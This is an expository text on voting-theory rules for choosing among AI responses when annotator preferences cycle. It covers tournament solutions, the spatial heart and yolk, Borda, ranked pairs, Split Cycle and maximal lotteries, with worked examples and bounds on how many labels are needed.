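The **Banks set**, which Jeffrey Banks introduced in 1985, is built from groups of responses that contain no cycle, so each group has a clear ranking. If adding any other response would create a cycle, the group's top response belongs to the Banks set. In the example, the groups that cannot be extended are A, B and D, with A on top; B, D and C, with B on top; and C and A, with C on top. The Banks set is therefore A, B and C.

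Finding one member of the Banks set is easy. A computer goes through the responses in any order and keeps each one that beats everything kept so far, and the last one kept is a member. Finding all the members is much harder, because deciding whether a given response belongs is NP-complete. The running time of every known method can grow very quickly with the number of responses, though for ten responses a computer can still check all 1,024 subsets. The Banks set also does not fix the problem with E, because it keeps D when E is present.

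The **minimal covering set** fixes this problem. A set of responses is a covering set if, whenever one outside response is added, some member covers it within the enlarged set. Bhaskar Dutta proved in 1988 that every tournament has exactly one smallest covering set. For the five responses here, it is A, B and C. B covers D when D is added to those three, and A covers E when E is added instead. Because the test adds D and E separately, E cannot prevent B from covering D.

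The **bipartisan set** comes from a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose response wins the majority vote takes a point from the other. Every tournament has a unique optimal way to randomise in this game, and the bipartisan set contains the responses chosen with positive probability. In the example, A, B and C each have a probability of one third. This mixture scores zero on average against A, B or C, and gains a third of a point on average against D, because A and B beat D and C loses to it. Adding E does not change the result. The bipartisan set always lies inside the minimal covering set, and linear programming finds it efficiently.

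| Rule | Cost of finding the whole set | Share kept in large coin-flip tournaments | Can removing a rejected response change the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Proportional to the number of pairs | Almost always everything | No |
| Uncovered set | Polynomial, about m^2.38 | Almost always everything | Yes |
| Banks set | NP-complete to test membership | Almost always everything | Yes |
| Minimal covering set | Polynomial | Almost always everything | No |
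| Bipartisan set | Polynomial | Half on average | No |

The tournament equilibrium set, a more selective rule with a recursive definition, is even harder to compute. Dickey and Terzoglou (2026) prove in *The Tournament Equilibrium Set Is PSPACE-Complete, Even under Hereditary Uniqueness* that deciding whether a response belongs to it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

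Of the rules in the table, the bipartisan set is the strongest candidate to replace the uncovered set. It is easy to compute, and rejected responses cannot affect it. A slightly stronger property, stability, also requires that a rule that selects the same set from two menus select that set from the menus combined. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2018), in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, prove that no stable rule is more selective than the bipartisan set. According to *Generalized Kings and Single-Elimination Winners in Random Tournaments*, any stable rule keeps at least half the responses on average when coin flips decide every pair.

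Some refinements are more selective because they give up these protections. Ismaili Alaoui and Mande study strong kings, a stricter version of kings that Ho and Chang proposed in 2003. A strong king must have more two-step routes to each response that beats it than that response has back to it. Counting the routes shows that this is the same as never losing to a response with more wins. In the nine-annotator example, A and B qualify, but C does not, because it has one win and loses to B, which has two. However, one of B's wins is over D, its clumsy near-copy. If D is removed, A, B and C have one win each, so all three are strong kings.

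None of these rules can choose among A, B and C once D is eliminated. The three arrows form a symmetrical cycle, so a rule that uses only the arrows and treats all responses alike must keep all three. To pick one, a developer has to use the margins, draw lots, or find some other reason to prefer one response.

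## What is the heart, and when can it be applied?

The rules so far treat responses as separate items on a list. The political scientist Norman Schofield proposed the heart for options that vary continuously, such as tax rates or party platforms. It applies the idea of covering to small changes only. The heart can help with AI responses only if they can sensibly be treated as points in a space.

### Responses as points

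Suppose answers to the Schrödinger's cat question differ only in length and technical detail, so each answer is a point on a plane. Each annotator has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two answers is nearer to it. Voting theorists call this the spatial model.

If answers differ only in length and the number of annotators is odd, the median annotator's ideal length beats every other length in a majority vote. Duncan Black published this result in 1948. If answers also differ on a second dimension, there is usually no answer that beats all the others.

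With an odd number of annotators, an answer x can be unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. A median line is one with no more than half of the ideal points strictly on either side. If x lies off some median line, the nearest point on that line is closer than x to every ideal point on the line or beyond it. The annotators with those ideal points are a majority, so x is beaten.

The core is the set of points that no majority wants to replace. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains Charles Plott's 1967 condition for a point x to be in the core. If no two annotators share an ideal point, one of them must have theirs exactly at x, and the rest must pair off on exactly opposite sides of x. Real preferences will almost never meet this condition.

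Panels with an even number of annotators are slightly more likely to have a core. *Dominance in Spatial Voting with Imprecise Ideals* (Martin, Nganmeni and Tovey, 2019) reports that in two dimensions, a core can survive small changes when the number of voters is even, but the chance of having one falls quickly as the number grows. In three or more dimensions, almost no arrangement has a core unless the panel is very small.

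*Social equilibrium and cycles on compact sets* (Schofield, 1984) shows that, with convex preferences, a core exists if the number of dimensions is at most the Nakamura number minus two. Preferences are convex if anyone who prefers two answers to a third also prefers everything between those two to the third. The Nakamura number is the smallest number of majorities that have no member in common. For most panels it is three, so the condition guarantees a core only in one dimension.

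Four annotators are again a special case, because a majority is three people and any three majorities share a member. The Nakamura number is therefore four, which guarantees a core in two dimensions as well as one. If one ideal point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is the core. Otherwise, the core is where the diagonals of the quadrilateral formed by the four points cross.

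### Majority votes can lead anywhere

Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that, when there is no core, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point in the space to any other. Someone who controls the order of the votes and knows how everyone will vote could lead the group to an answer they all dislike.

Three votes are enough to do this when A, B and C, which now stand for annotators, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The first answer is at the centre, one unit from each annotator. Two annotators vote for each new proposal, which lies 95% of the way from the current answer to its mirror image across the line joining those two annotators.

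| Vote | In favour | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | B and C | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | A and C | 1.90 | 2.52 | 0.88 |
| 3 | A and B | 1.71 | 2.38 | 3.30 |

Each vote moves the answer closer to two of the three annotators, but by the end it is farther from all three than when it started. All three would then vote to return it to the centre, which completes the cycle.

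The theorem shows that such a chain exists, not that ordinary voting will follow one. The proposals in the chain have to jump back and forth across the triangle. Miller notes that people often confuse McKelvey's theorem with a different one that Schofield proved in 1978. If the answer has to move continuously instead of jumping, majority votes in two dimensions can take it almost nowhere outside the Pareto set. With straight-line distances, that set is the area enclosed by the outermost ideal points.

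### How the yolk limits the uncovered set

In a space without a core, the top cycle is the whole space. The uncovered set is much smaller, and its size depends on how far the median lines are from meeting at one point. Let c be the centre and r the radius of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line.

An answer x beats any answer y that is more than 2r farther from c than x is. To prove this, draw the line halfway between x and y, at right angles to the segment that joins them. Anyone whose ideal point is on x's side of the line prefers x. The distance from c to this halfway line is

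(|y − c|² − |x − c|²) / (2|x − y|).

Since |x − y| is at most |x − c| + |y − c|, this distance is more than r, so the whole yolk lies on x's side. One median line runs parallel to the halfway line. It meets the yolk, so it is also on x's side, and a majority of ideal points lie on or beyond it.

Using this result twice shows that the uncovered set lies within 4r of the centre c, a bound McKelvey published in 1986. Any answer that beats c is at most 2r from c, so it beats everything more than 4r from c. Since c also beats all of those distant answers, it covers them.

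The bound is usually loose. *In Search of the Uncovered Set* (Miller, 2007) found that, in computer experiments with more than about 15 ideal points, the edge of the uncovered set was typically between 2r and 2.5r from the centre, or about 3r when most ideal points were near the edge of the group.

Larger panels often have smaller yolks. Craig Tovey proved in 1990 that the yolk's expected radius shrinks toward zero as more people are drawn at random from a distribution with a well-defined centre, such as a two-dimensional bell curve. Three equal camps at the corners of a triangle have no such centre, so adding people equally to each camp leaves the yolk the same size.

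Martin and colleagues give the radius a practical meaning. Suppose a developer knows each annotator's ideal point only to within some margin, and replaces an answer only if a majority would prefer the new one wherever their ideal points lie within that margin. If the margin is smaller than r, some replacement passes this test whatever the current answer is. Once the margin reaches r, no replacement for the answer at the yolk's centre passes. So when the yolk is small, even a little uncertainty about what annotators want justifies staying near the centre.

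### Covering, but only nearby

McKelvey's theorem relies on large jumps, whereas the heart depends only on what happens close to each point. Miller characterises the heart as the locally uncovered set.

The heart is the set of points that are not locally covered. A point x is locally covered if every neighbourhood of x contains a point y such that y beats x and every point in that neighbourhood that beats y also beats x.

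The comparison must include the whole neighbourhood of x. If it included only the points very close to y, almost every beaten point would count as locally covered, because any point close enough to y also beats x.

Schofield set out the heart formally in 1993 and 1995. In *Refinements of the Heart* (1996), Austen-Smith reviews that work and proposes two smaller sets within the heart.

Schofield and Ozdemir (2008), in *Political Bargaining under Democracy and Autocracy*, describe the two-dimensional heart as the star-shaped figure bounded by the median lines when the core is empty. Miller describes it as all the points inside any triangle formed by three median lines.

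With three annotators, the sides of their triangle are median lines, so the heart is the whole triangle. A cycle near the centre of an equilateral triangle shows why. A and B both like a small step from the centre toward the midpoint of side AB. A and C both like an equally small second step in the direction of the midpoint of side AC. Together, the steps move the answer toward A and away from B and C, so B and C vote to return to the centre. The steps can be arbitrarily small, so this cycle fits inside any neighbourhood of the centre.

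Similar cycles exist at every point inside any triangle. From a point outside the triangle, a small step toward it brings the answer closer to all three annotators, so the heart excludes such points. For three annotators, the heart therefore removes only answers that everyone would change in the same direction. It does no better on Epstein's problem of dividing a benefit among three people, because a small change can always take from one person and give to the other two.

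### Five annotators at the corners of a pentagon

The heart is more selective when five annotators' ideal points form a regular pentagon. The diagonals are median lines, but the sides are not, because three ideal points lie to one side of each. The diagonals form a five-pointed star, and the heart is the filled star, which covers about 47% of the pentagon's area.

The excluded areas are the five gaps between neighbouring tips of the star. At any point in a gap, a majority approves of a small change exactly when the annotator at the opposite corner does, because the other four never combine to outvote that person. Since one person's preferences do not cycle, a small step toward that annotator's ideal point covers the original answer locally.

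Miller computed the uncovered set for the same pentagon and found that it extends almost to the edges all the way round, so it includes points in the gaps that the heart leaves out. The heart also includes the tips of the star, which are the annotators' ideal points. The uncovered set excludes each tip because the centre of the pentagon beats it by four votes to one, and every point that beats the centre also beats the tip.

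Neither the heart nor the uncovered set contains the other, even though Schofield presents the heart as a generalisation of the uncovered set. A point in the heart survives every small change but can still be ruled out by a distant alternative, and a point that a small change would improve can still be in the uncovered set. A developer revising a draft bit by bit might care more about small changes, while one choosing between finished drafts has no reason to ignore distant alternatives.

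### What Schofield's continuity results promise

Schofield (1999) proves in *The C1 topology on the space of smooth preference profiles* that the heart always contains at least one point and is closed, meaning it includes its own boundary. If preferences are smooth and convex, the heart also lies within the Pareto set.

He then considers what happens when preferences change. On the space of smooth, convex preferences, the heart is lower hemi-continuous, which means that for any answer in the heart, a slight change in preferences leaves a close answer in the new heart. The heart also has a continuous selection, which means there is at least one way to pick a single answer from it so that the pick moves gradually as preferences change. There may be many such ways.

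Schofield concludes that the heart converges to the core when a core exists, but a small change in one annotator's ideal point can still turn the heart from a single point into a long, thin triangle. If four annotators have ideal points one unit north, south, east and west of a fifth annotator's, the fifth ideal point is the Condorcet winner and the only point in the heart. If that point moves 0.01 units north, the heart becomes the triangle formed by the median lines through the eastern, western and fifth ideal points, which is only 0.01 units high but two units long.

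The new heart still contains points very close to the old winner, as lower hemi-continuity requires, and its area is tiny. But it now reaches the ideal points of two annotators who were each one unit from that winner. The uncovered set stays closer to the old winner. The yolk's centre is next to the old winner and its radius is about 0.005, so by McKelvey's bound every uncovered point lies within about 0.02 of that centre.

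In these results, "slightly" means that both the preferences and the directions in which people want an answer to change shift very little everywhere in the space. Moving every ideal point a short distance meets this condition, but replacing one annotator with another who has different tastes does not. The results also do not cover a label that flips from one response to the other. Continuity therefore does not guarantee that nine sampled annotators will produce a heart close to the one for the whole public.

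### A correction for even-sized panels

Political scientists long relied on Gary Cox's 1987 result that the uncovered set coincides with the core whenever a core exists. His proof needs an odd number of voters. *The uncovered set and the core* (Bhattacharya, Brosi and Ciardiello, 2018) shows that the result can fail when the number is even.

Their counterexample puts four voters at the corners of a square, where the core is the single point at the centre. A point halfway from the centre to the middle of one side ties with the centre, because the two voters on that side prefer it and the other two prefer the centre. The centre therefore does not cover this point, since a point can only cover points that it beats.

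They work out the whole uncovered set under Gillies's definition. It has four petals that meet at the centre of the square and spread to its sides. By simple geometry, the petals fill about 57% of the square. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that, for an even number of voters, a single-point core is the whole uncovered set only if that point is a Condorcet winner.

Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) argue in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that some finite chain of majority votes leads to such a core from any other point, even though the core does not beat every alternative directly. They assume an even number of voters (at least four) with straight-line preferences, no three ideal points on a line, and a single core point in the interior of the space. Like McKelvey's theorem, this result shows that a path exists, but not that voters will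 take it.

### Where committees end up

Laboratory experiments have tested whether real groups' decisions range as widely as McKelvey's theorem allows. In 1978, Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott had committees vote on points in a plane and compared the results with 16 theories. They rejected 12 of them, and noticed that the results did not scatter as the theorems about cycles might suggest.

In *The uncovered set and its applications*, Bianco, Kam and colleagues report a later analysis of one series of those experiments. In that series, 12 of the 15 committees chose a point inside the uncovered set, and another chose one very close to it. The researchers also report 103 sessions of their own. Each participant earned more money the closer the final outcome was to an assigned ideal point. Voting began outside the Pareto set, randomly chosen participants made proposals, and the session ended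 when a majority voted to stop.

| Group and layout | Sessions | In the uncovered set | In it or just outside | In the Pareto set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, first layout | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 people, second layout | 28 | 17 | 21 | 26 |
| 35 people, first layout | 25 | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| 35 people, second layout | 22 | 10 | 13 | 22 |

The second layout for five people is the most persuasive. Seventeen of the 28 outcomes landed in the uncovered set, which took up only 18% of the Pareto set. About five would have landed there if the outcomes had been spread evenly over the Pareto set. The perfect score in the first layout is less impressive, because the uncovered set took up 64% of the Pareto set.

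The larger groups fit the theory less well, with 27 of 47 outcomes outside the uncovered set. The outcomes do cluster, and Bianco and colleagues call the overall record impressive, but the results are hard to reconcile with their stronger claim that majority rule confines choices to the uncovered set. Members of the large groups could communicate little or not at all, which makes them more like annotators than members of the small groups, who could exchange messages freely.

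These experiments tested the uncovered set, not the heart. The evidence for the heart comes mostly from case studies of coalition bargaining. Schofield and Ozdemir place Israel's parties on a plane of attitudes to security and religion. After the 1992 election, the Labor Party's position was the core, and Labor was able to form a minority government. After the 1988 election, there was no core. The small religious party Shas helped define the edge of the heart and could bargain with both the largest parties. The heart helps make sense of this history, but these case studies are a weak test of the theory because they are few and were chosen to illustrate it.

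Even strong evidence of this kind would only help predict what a group will settle on through bargaining. It would not show that a developer ought to choose from the same set.

### Could the heart work for AI responses?

Nobody appears to have published a use of the heart in reward modelling or language-model training. One obstacle to using it there is that annotators usually judge a short list of finished texts, and such a list doesn't define what counts as a small change from one text to another.

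On a bare list, the natural convention is to treat each response alone as a neighbourhood of itself. No response beats itself, so no response is locally covered and the heart excludes nothing. In the example with nine annotators and four responses, the heart would keep D, and it would also keep a fifth response that lost to all the others. If the only neighbourhood is instead the whole list, local covering is the same as ordinary covering, and the heart is the uncovered set, which contains A, B and C.

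Between these extremes, the result depends on which responses count as close. Suppose B and D are neighbours because D is B with a clumsy layout, while A and C have no neighbours. B beats D, so the heart drops D and keeps the other three. If the developer instead groups the responses by readability, putting A with B and C with D, then A beats B and D beats C, so the heart contains A and D. It drops B and keeps D even though all nine annotators prefer B to D.

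A developer could try to find a more principled space, such as an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Schofield's continuity results require preferences to change smoothly across the space, but preferences may not change smoothly across an embedding, because adding "not" to an answer can make it false while barely moving it. A point between two texts may also correspond to no text, so annotators could not judge it.

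Embeddings also have too many dimensions, often hundreds or more. Suppose nine annotators have ideal points in a space of at least eight dimensions, and the points do not all fit into fewer than eight. For any answer inside the figure with these points as its corners, each annotator has a small change that only they dislike. The nine changes can be chosen so that each wins by eight votes to one and together they return the answer to its starting point. Such cycles exist in every neighbourhood of every answer inside the figure, so the heart contains the whole interior. It rules out only answers that all nine annotators would change in the same direction. Treating a language model's billions of parameters as the space would cause the same problem.

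The heart is more likely to be useful when a developer can adjust two or three attributes, such as length and technical detail, and has many more annotators than attributes. To check whether annotators' preferences change smoothly, the developer would need them to compare versions that differ only slightly. But those preferences are likely to be weak, and the memory study found that weak preferences are often unstable.

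## How can one answer be chosen from a cycle?

In the nine-annotator example, the uncovered set leaves A, B and C, but a chatbot usually has to give one answer. To narrow the choice further, a developer can count wins or votes, set aside the narrowest majorities, or pick at random. These methods all use the same table of margins, but they don't all pick the same winner.

### Counting wins or counting votes

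A response's Copeland score is the number of other responses it beats. A and B each have two wins, and C and D each have one, so A and B tie for first. Copeland winners are never covered, as shown earlier, but *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) notes that they can lie outside both the minimal covering set and the Banks set.

A response's Borda score is the average share of annotators who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. If every alternative is equally likely, the score ranks responses by their total votes across all pairs. B receives 3 + 7 + 9 = 19 of a possible 27 votes, A receives 16, D 10 and C 9. Borda therefore picks B, although six of the nine annotators prefer A to B.

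Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours broadly acceptable compromises over divisive responses. B seems to be such a compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while three annotators rank A last. Critics usually object that such a rule rewards bland answers.

Borda can also fail to select a Condorcet winner. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, so it is the Condorcet winner, but red has a Borda score of seven, blue six and green two. Without green, which everybody ranks below red, blue would win 3–2. This matters for AI training because a standard reward model, under ideal conditions, ranks responses by their Borda scores, as a later section explains.

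### Setting aside the narrowest majorities

Minimax picks the response whose worst defeat is the smallest. A loses only to C, by one vote. B loses to A by three, C loses to B and D by five each, and D loses to B by nine. Minimax therefore picks A.

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from the largest margin to the smallest. It accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts B over D, then B over C and D over C, then A over B and A over D. It rejects C over A, and the final ranking is A, B, D, C.

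*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) proposes a rule that finds the narrowest majority in each cycle, discards those majorities, and selects every response with no remaining defeats. The example has three cycles: A, B, C; A, D, C; and A, B, D, C. C's win over A is the narrowest majority in all three, so A is the only winner. In other cases, the rule can select several responses and needs a tie-break.

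Five annotators could still object that they prefer C to A. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) describes how to answer such an objection by pointing to the larger majorities that prefer A to B and B to C. Every Split Cycle winner can be defended this way. If another response beats the winner, a chain of majorities leads from the winner back to that response, and each majority in the chain is at least as large as the one that beat the winner.

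Any single choice overrules a majority, and choosing A overrules the smallest one. That doesn't make the five annotators in that majority wrong. Holliday and Pacuit discuss another nine-voter cycle, with margins of one, three and five, and also consider it fairest to elect the option with the narrowest defeat.

### A lottery that no response beats

A maximal lottery gives each response a probability so that no response or other lottery beats it on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and others have rediscovered it several times. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) calls it a von Neumann winner.

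The definition uses the same two-player game as the bipartisan set, except that the winner gains the margin in points instead of one point, and the loser loses as many. Because the game is the same for both players, neither has an advantage, and John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some way of randomising the choice never loses points on average, whatever the opponent does.

To find it for the nine annotators, let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C, and try leaving D out. The lottery should tie with each response it uses. Against A, B loses by three and C wins by one. Against C, A loses by one and B wins by five. So

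−3b + c = 0 and −a + 5b = 0.

This gives c = 3b and a = 5b. Since the probabilities add up to one, A gets 5/9, B gets 1/9 and C gets 3/9. The table shows a check of the result against every possible opponent.

| Opponent | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Contribution of C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −3/9 | +3/9 | 0 |
| B | +15/9 | 0 | −15/9 | 0 |
| C | −5/9 | +5/9 | 0 | 0 |
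| D | +15/9 | +9/9 | −15/9 | +1 |

No single response beats a maximal lottery, so no mixture of responses can either. When the number of annotators is odd and there are no ties, there is exactly one maximal lottery.

Minimax and the maximal lottery both maximize the worst-case margin. Minimax chooses a single response, A, whose worst-case margin is −1. The maximal lottery can choose a mixture of responses, which raises the worst case to zero.

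Moving a response up in one annotator's ranking can lower its probability of being chosen, because in a three-way cycle each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose two more annotators join, one ranking the responses A, C, B, D and the other ranking them in reverse. Their rankings cancel out, so the lottery stays the same. If the first annotator then moves C above A, C's lead over A grows from one vote to three, but C's probability falls from 33% to 27%, while B's rises from 11% to 27%.

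### How the lottery relates to the uncovered set

The bipartisan set, which comes from the game in which every win is worth one point, always lies inside the uncovered set. The name can be confusing because *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for the responses that have positive probability in the game with margins.

That second set can include a covered response. In a version of the nine-annotator example with the same arrows but different margins, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 3, C beats A by 5, D beats C by 9, and A and B each beat D by 1. A large enough panel could produce these margins. B still covers D, but the maximal lottery gives D a probability of one third and B a probability of zero. Minimax, ranked pairs and Split Cycle all pick D as the only winner.

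With an odd number of annotators and no ties, there is only one maximal lottery, and it gives probability only to responses in the weighted uncovered set. Suppose it gave some probability to a response y that another response x covers in the weighted sense. Moving that probability to x would not lower the lottery's margin against any opponent, so the result would be a second maximal lottery, which is impossible. A developer who wants to exclude every covered response can remove them first and then apply any of these rules to the rest.

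### Near-copies can change the winner

Voting theorists call B and D clones because no annotator ranks another response between them. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether a response outside the group wins. Conitzer and colleagues think this property matters for chatbots, whose responses to a prompt are often very similar.

Borda fails the test in the nine-annotator example. Without D, A and B tie on 10 votes each and C has 7. Adding D, which everybody considers worse than B, breaks the tie. B gains nine votes and A only six, so B wins. B looked like a compromise because nobody ranks it last, but without D, two annotators would.

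If the developer replaced D with a copy of A that everybody ranks just below A, Borda would pick A. Replacing D with two such copies of C would be enough to elect C, with 25 votes to B's 24. So whoever generates the responses can decide the winner without changing anyone's opinion of A, B or C.

| Rule | Without D | With D | Independent of clones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | A and B tie | No |
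| Borda | A and B tie | B | No |
| Minimax | A | A | No |
| Ranked pairs | A | A | Yes, with a suitable tie-break |
| Split Cycle | A | A | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | A 5/9, B 1/9, C 3/9 | A 5/9, B 1/9, C 3/9 | Yes |

Minimax passes in this example but fails in others. Suppose five of nine annotators prefer a short answer to a long one, so the short answer wins. The developer then replaces the short answer with three versions of it, all of which the same five annotators still prefer to the long answer. If the annotators split evenly over the order of the versions, each version can lose to another by 6–3, while the long answer loses to all three by only 5–4, so minimax now picks the long answer.

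Independence of clones doesn't stop a rule from choosing the wrong member of a group of clones. Composition consistency, which *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) treats as the stronger requirement, also covers the choice within the group.

A second gap concerns responses that are worse than another response but aren't clones of it. Suppose 13 annotators rank four responses: five choose X, Y, Z, W; four choose Y, Z, W, X; two choose Y, W, X, Z; and two choose W, X, Y, Z. All 13 rank Z below Y. Without Z, ranked pairs elects Y. With Z, it elects X, because X's win over Z and Z's win over W are each larger than W's win over X. Split Cycle elects only Y without Z, but both X and Y with it.

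Döring and colleagues prove that their River method avoids this problem, given a suitable tie-break. River works like ranked pairs but also skips any majority against a response that already has an accepted defeat. In this example it elects Y with or without Z, and in the nine-annotator example it elects A. The maximal lottery is also unaffected by Z, since moving Z's probability to Y can only help.

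Close paraphrases are harder to handle than exact clones. Halpern and colleagues warn that even a very slight difference between near-clones can change a maximal lottery. In a small example, five of nine annotators prefer P to Q, so the lottery gives P a probability of one. The developer then adds R, a rewording of P. Four annotators rank the three responses R, P, Q; four rank them Q, R, P; and one ranks them P, Q, R. Eight of the nine keep P and R next to each other, but the majority preferences now form a cycle, and the lottery gives Q a probability of 7/9. With 1,001 annotators, a single person who ranks Q between P and R could raise Q's probability from zero to 99.8%.

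Ranked pairs does little better here, because its choice between Q and R depends on the tie-break. In this case Borda gives the sensible answer, R, which is the new version of the old favourite.

Halpern and colleagues also describe a repair for Borda-like reward models, which gives less weight to responses that have many close neighbours. Its guarantee holds only if preferences change gradually as responses become less alike, so annotators must be almost evenly split between near-identical texts. The developer must choose how to measure similarity, and the guarantee would not cover B and D if that measure treated them as nearly identical, because all nine annotators prefer B to D.

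### Should a model answer at random?

The case for randomising is clearest in a symmetrical cycle, where three annotators rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. No rule that treats all annotators equally and all responses equally can pick a single winner. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that standard training would probably come to favour one of the three by accident, and that giving each a probability of one third would reflect the group better. Conitzer and colleagues argue that always giving the same answer to a controversial question leaves out one side's considerations.

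If a lottery is maximal for each of two separate groups, it is also maximal for the groups combined, because adding two margins that are at least zero cannot give a negative one. Khalaf and colleagues note that no deterministic rule has this consistency along with independence of clones and the other properties of maximal lotteries.

In the nine-annotator example, two people who ask the same question would get different answers 57% of the time. A third of users would get C, although seven of the nine annotators prefer B to C. The guarantee that nothing beats the lottery holds only before the draw, because whichever answer is drawn, a majority of annotators prefers another one. Choosing by lottery may be acceptable when the answers differ in length or tone, but it is much harder to defend when they give conflicting medical advice.

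*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), which makes the theoretical case for maximal lotteries, quotes Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover, who thought it impossible to say without more evidence whether people would accept such reliance on chance. Language models already generate text partly at random, so their users may mind randomness less than voters would, but this is a guess.

Randomising also protects minorities less than one might expect. The maximal lottery always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, even if 49% of people prefer something else. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the problem with three AI models and two groups of users. English and Spanish speakers both prefer model 1 to model 2, and model 2 to model 3, by 80% to 20%. English speakers also prefer model 1 to model 3 by that margin, but Spanish speakers prefer model 3 to model 1.

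If 49% of users speak English, the lottery picks models 1 and 3 with a probability of just under half each, but at 51% it always picks model 1. The Spanish figures are illustrative, since consistent annotators who judge every pair cannot produce three 80% majorities in a cycle. Smaller margins can cause the same kind of jump.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery that maximises the worst result across a range of possible populations. They tested it on votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models, and split the votes into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over four models and had a higher win rate in its worst group. This result for choosing between models may not carry over to choosing between answers to one prompt.

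The benefit of randomising depends on the size of the narrowest defeat. In the nine-annotator example, always answering A gives a worst-case win rate of 4/9, or 44%, against 50% for the lottery. Giving everyone the same answer seems worth losing six percentage points. In the symmetrical cycle, any fixed answer has a worst-case win rate of only 33%, so the argument for a lottery is much stronger.

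Conitzer and colleagues also suggest selecting several responses and combining them into one. For the Schrödinger's cat question, the model could give the short answer first and a longer explanation below it. But the combined text would be a new response, so annotators would have to compare it with A, B and C before anyone could say that annotators prefer it.

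## How many comparisons are needed before the set of winners can be trusted?

In the nine-annotator example, changing one label on C against A would make A the Condorcet winner and shrink the uncovered set from A, B and C to A alone. Some rules that pick a single answer give the same result with or without that change. Minimax, ranked pairs and Split Cycle choose A, and Borda chooses B. A developer may therefore need far fewer comparisons to trust one answer than to trust the whole set.

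If a rule uses only majority results, its set of winners stays the same until a share crosses 50%, and then the set can change completely, however small the movement was. Using margins does not always prevent such jumps. As C's lead over A shrinks toward zero, the maximal lottery's probability for A approaches 5/8, then jumps to one as soon as A takes the lead.

This is a problem only if the nine annotators are a sample rather than the whole group whose preferences matter. Suppose the public holds the same three rankings in the same proportions, 4:3:2, and the developer recruits a new random panel of nine. The cycle would appear only 46% of the time. A would be the Condorcet winner 37% of the time, B 14% and C 3%. With a panel of 101, the cycle would appear about 87% of the time.

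### A bound on the number of labels

Suppose a share 1/2 + Δ of the public prefers x to y, and m people drawn at random each label the pair once. The majority result can be wrong or tied only if the observed share falls at least Δ below the true one. The chance of that is at most exp(−2mΔ²) by Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent observations.

With several pairs, the chance that at least one result is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances. Alqithami (2026), in *Soft Tournament Equilibrium*, gives the bound as

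P(some majority result is wrong) ≤ Σ 2 · exp(−2mΔ²),

where the sum runs over all pairs, and m and Δ can differ from pair to pair. If every majority result is right, the top cycle, the uncovered set and every other rule based on those results are right too. The factor of 2 allows for errors in both directions. Only one direction can reverse a result, so the bound would also hold without it.

For C against A, the true share is 5/9 and Δ is 1/18. Setting 2 · exp(−2m/324) equal to 5% gives m = 162 · ln 40, or about 600 labels. The table shows how quickly this number grows as a pair gets closer to an even split. Its last column uses the normal approximation to estimate how many labels are actually needed to reduce the chance of a wrong result to 5%.

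| True share preferring x | Labels required by the bound | Labels needed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | about 15 |
| 60% | 185 | about 65 |
| 55.6% (C against A) | 598 | about 220 |
| 55% | 738 | about 270 |
| 51% | 18,445 | about 6,800 |

Collecting 600 labels on each of the six pairs would take 3,600 labels. Most would be unnecessary, because the results for the five pairs other than C against A are much clearer. A developer who knew the true shares could get the same 95% guarantee with 988 labels, using 634 on C against A, 125 each on A against B and A against D, 45 each on C against B and C against D, and 14 on B against D. In practice, the developer doesn't know the shares and is collecting labels to estimate them.

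### Why repeated labels count for less

The bound assumes that the labels on each pair are independent. The same person may judge several pairs, because adding up the chances of error does not require the pairs to be independent. But if the same person judges one pair many times, those labels are not separate evidence about the public.

In the extreme case, the nine annotators never change their minds. Asking each of them 67 times gives 603 labels on C against A, but the result is still 5–4 and says no more about the public than the first nine labels did. More generally, suppose each person labels the pair k times and any two labels from one person have correlation ρ. The m labels are then worth about

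m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If 60 people each give ten labels and ρ is 0.5, the 600 labels are worth about 109.

Enough repeats will average out careless errors, but the result still reflects only the preferences of those 60 people. Labels from different people can also be correlated, for instance if the annotators all learned the task from the same worked examples. Collecting more labels won't correct for recruiting from the wrong population, which the next section discusses.

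### How many results would have to change?

The sampling bound covers every pair, including pairs whose results don't affect the set of winners. The margin of victory measures how securely a response is in or out of that set. For a response in the set, it is the smallest number of majority results that would have to be reversed to remove it. For a response outside the set, it is the negative of the smallest number that would have to be reversed to add it. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) introduced the measure for tournaments.

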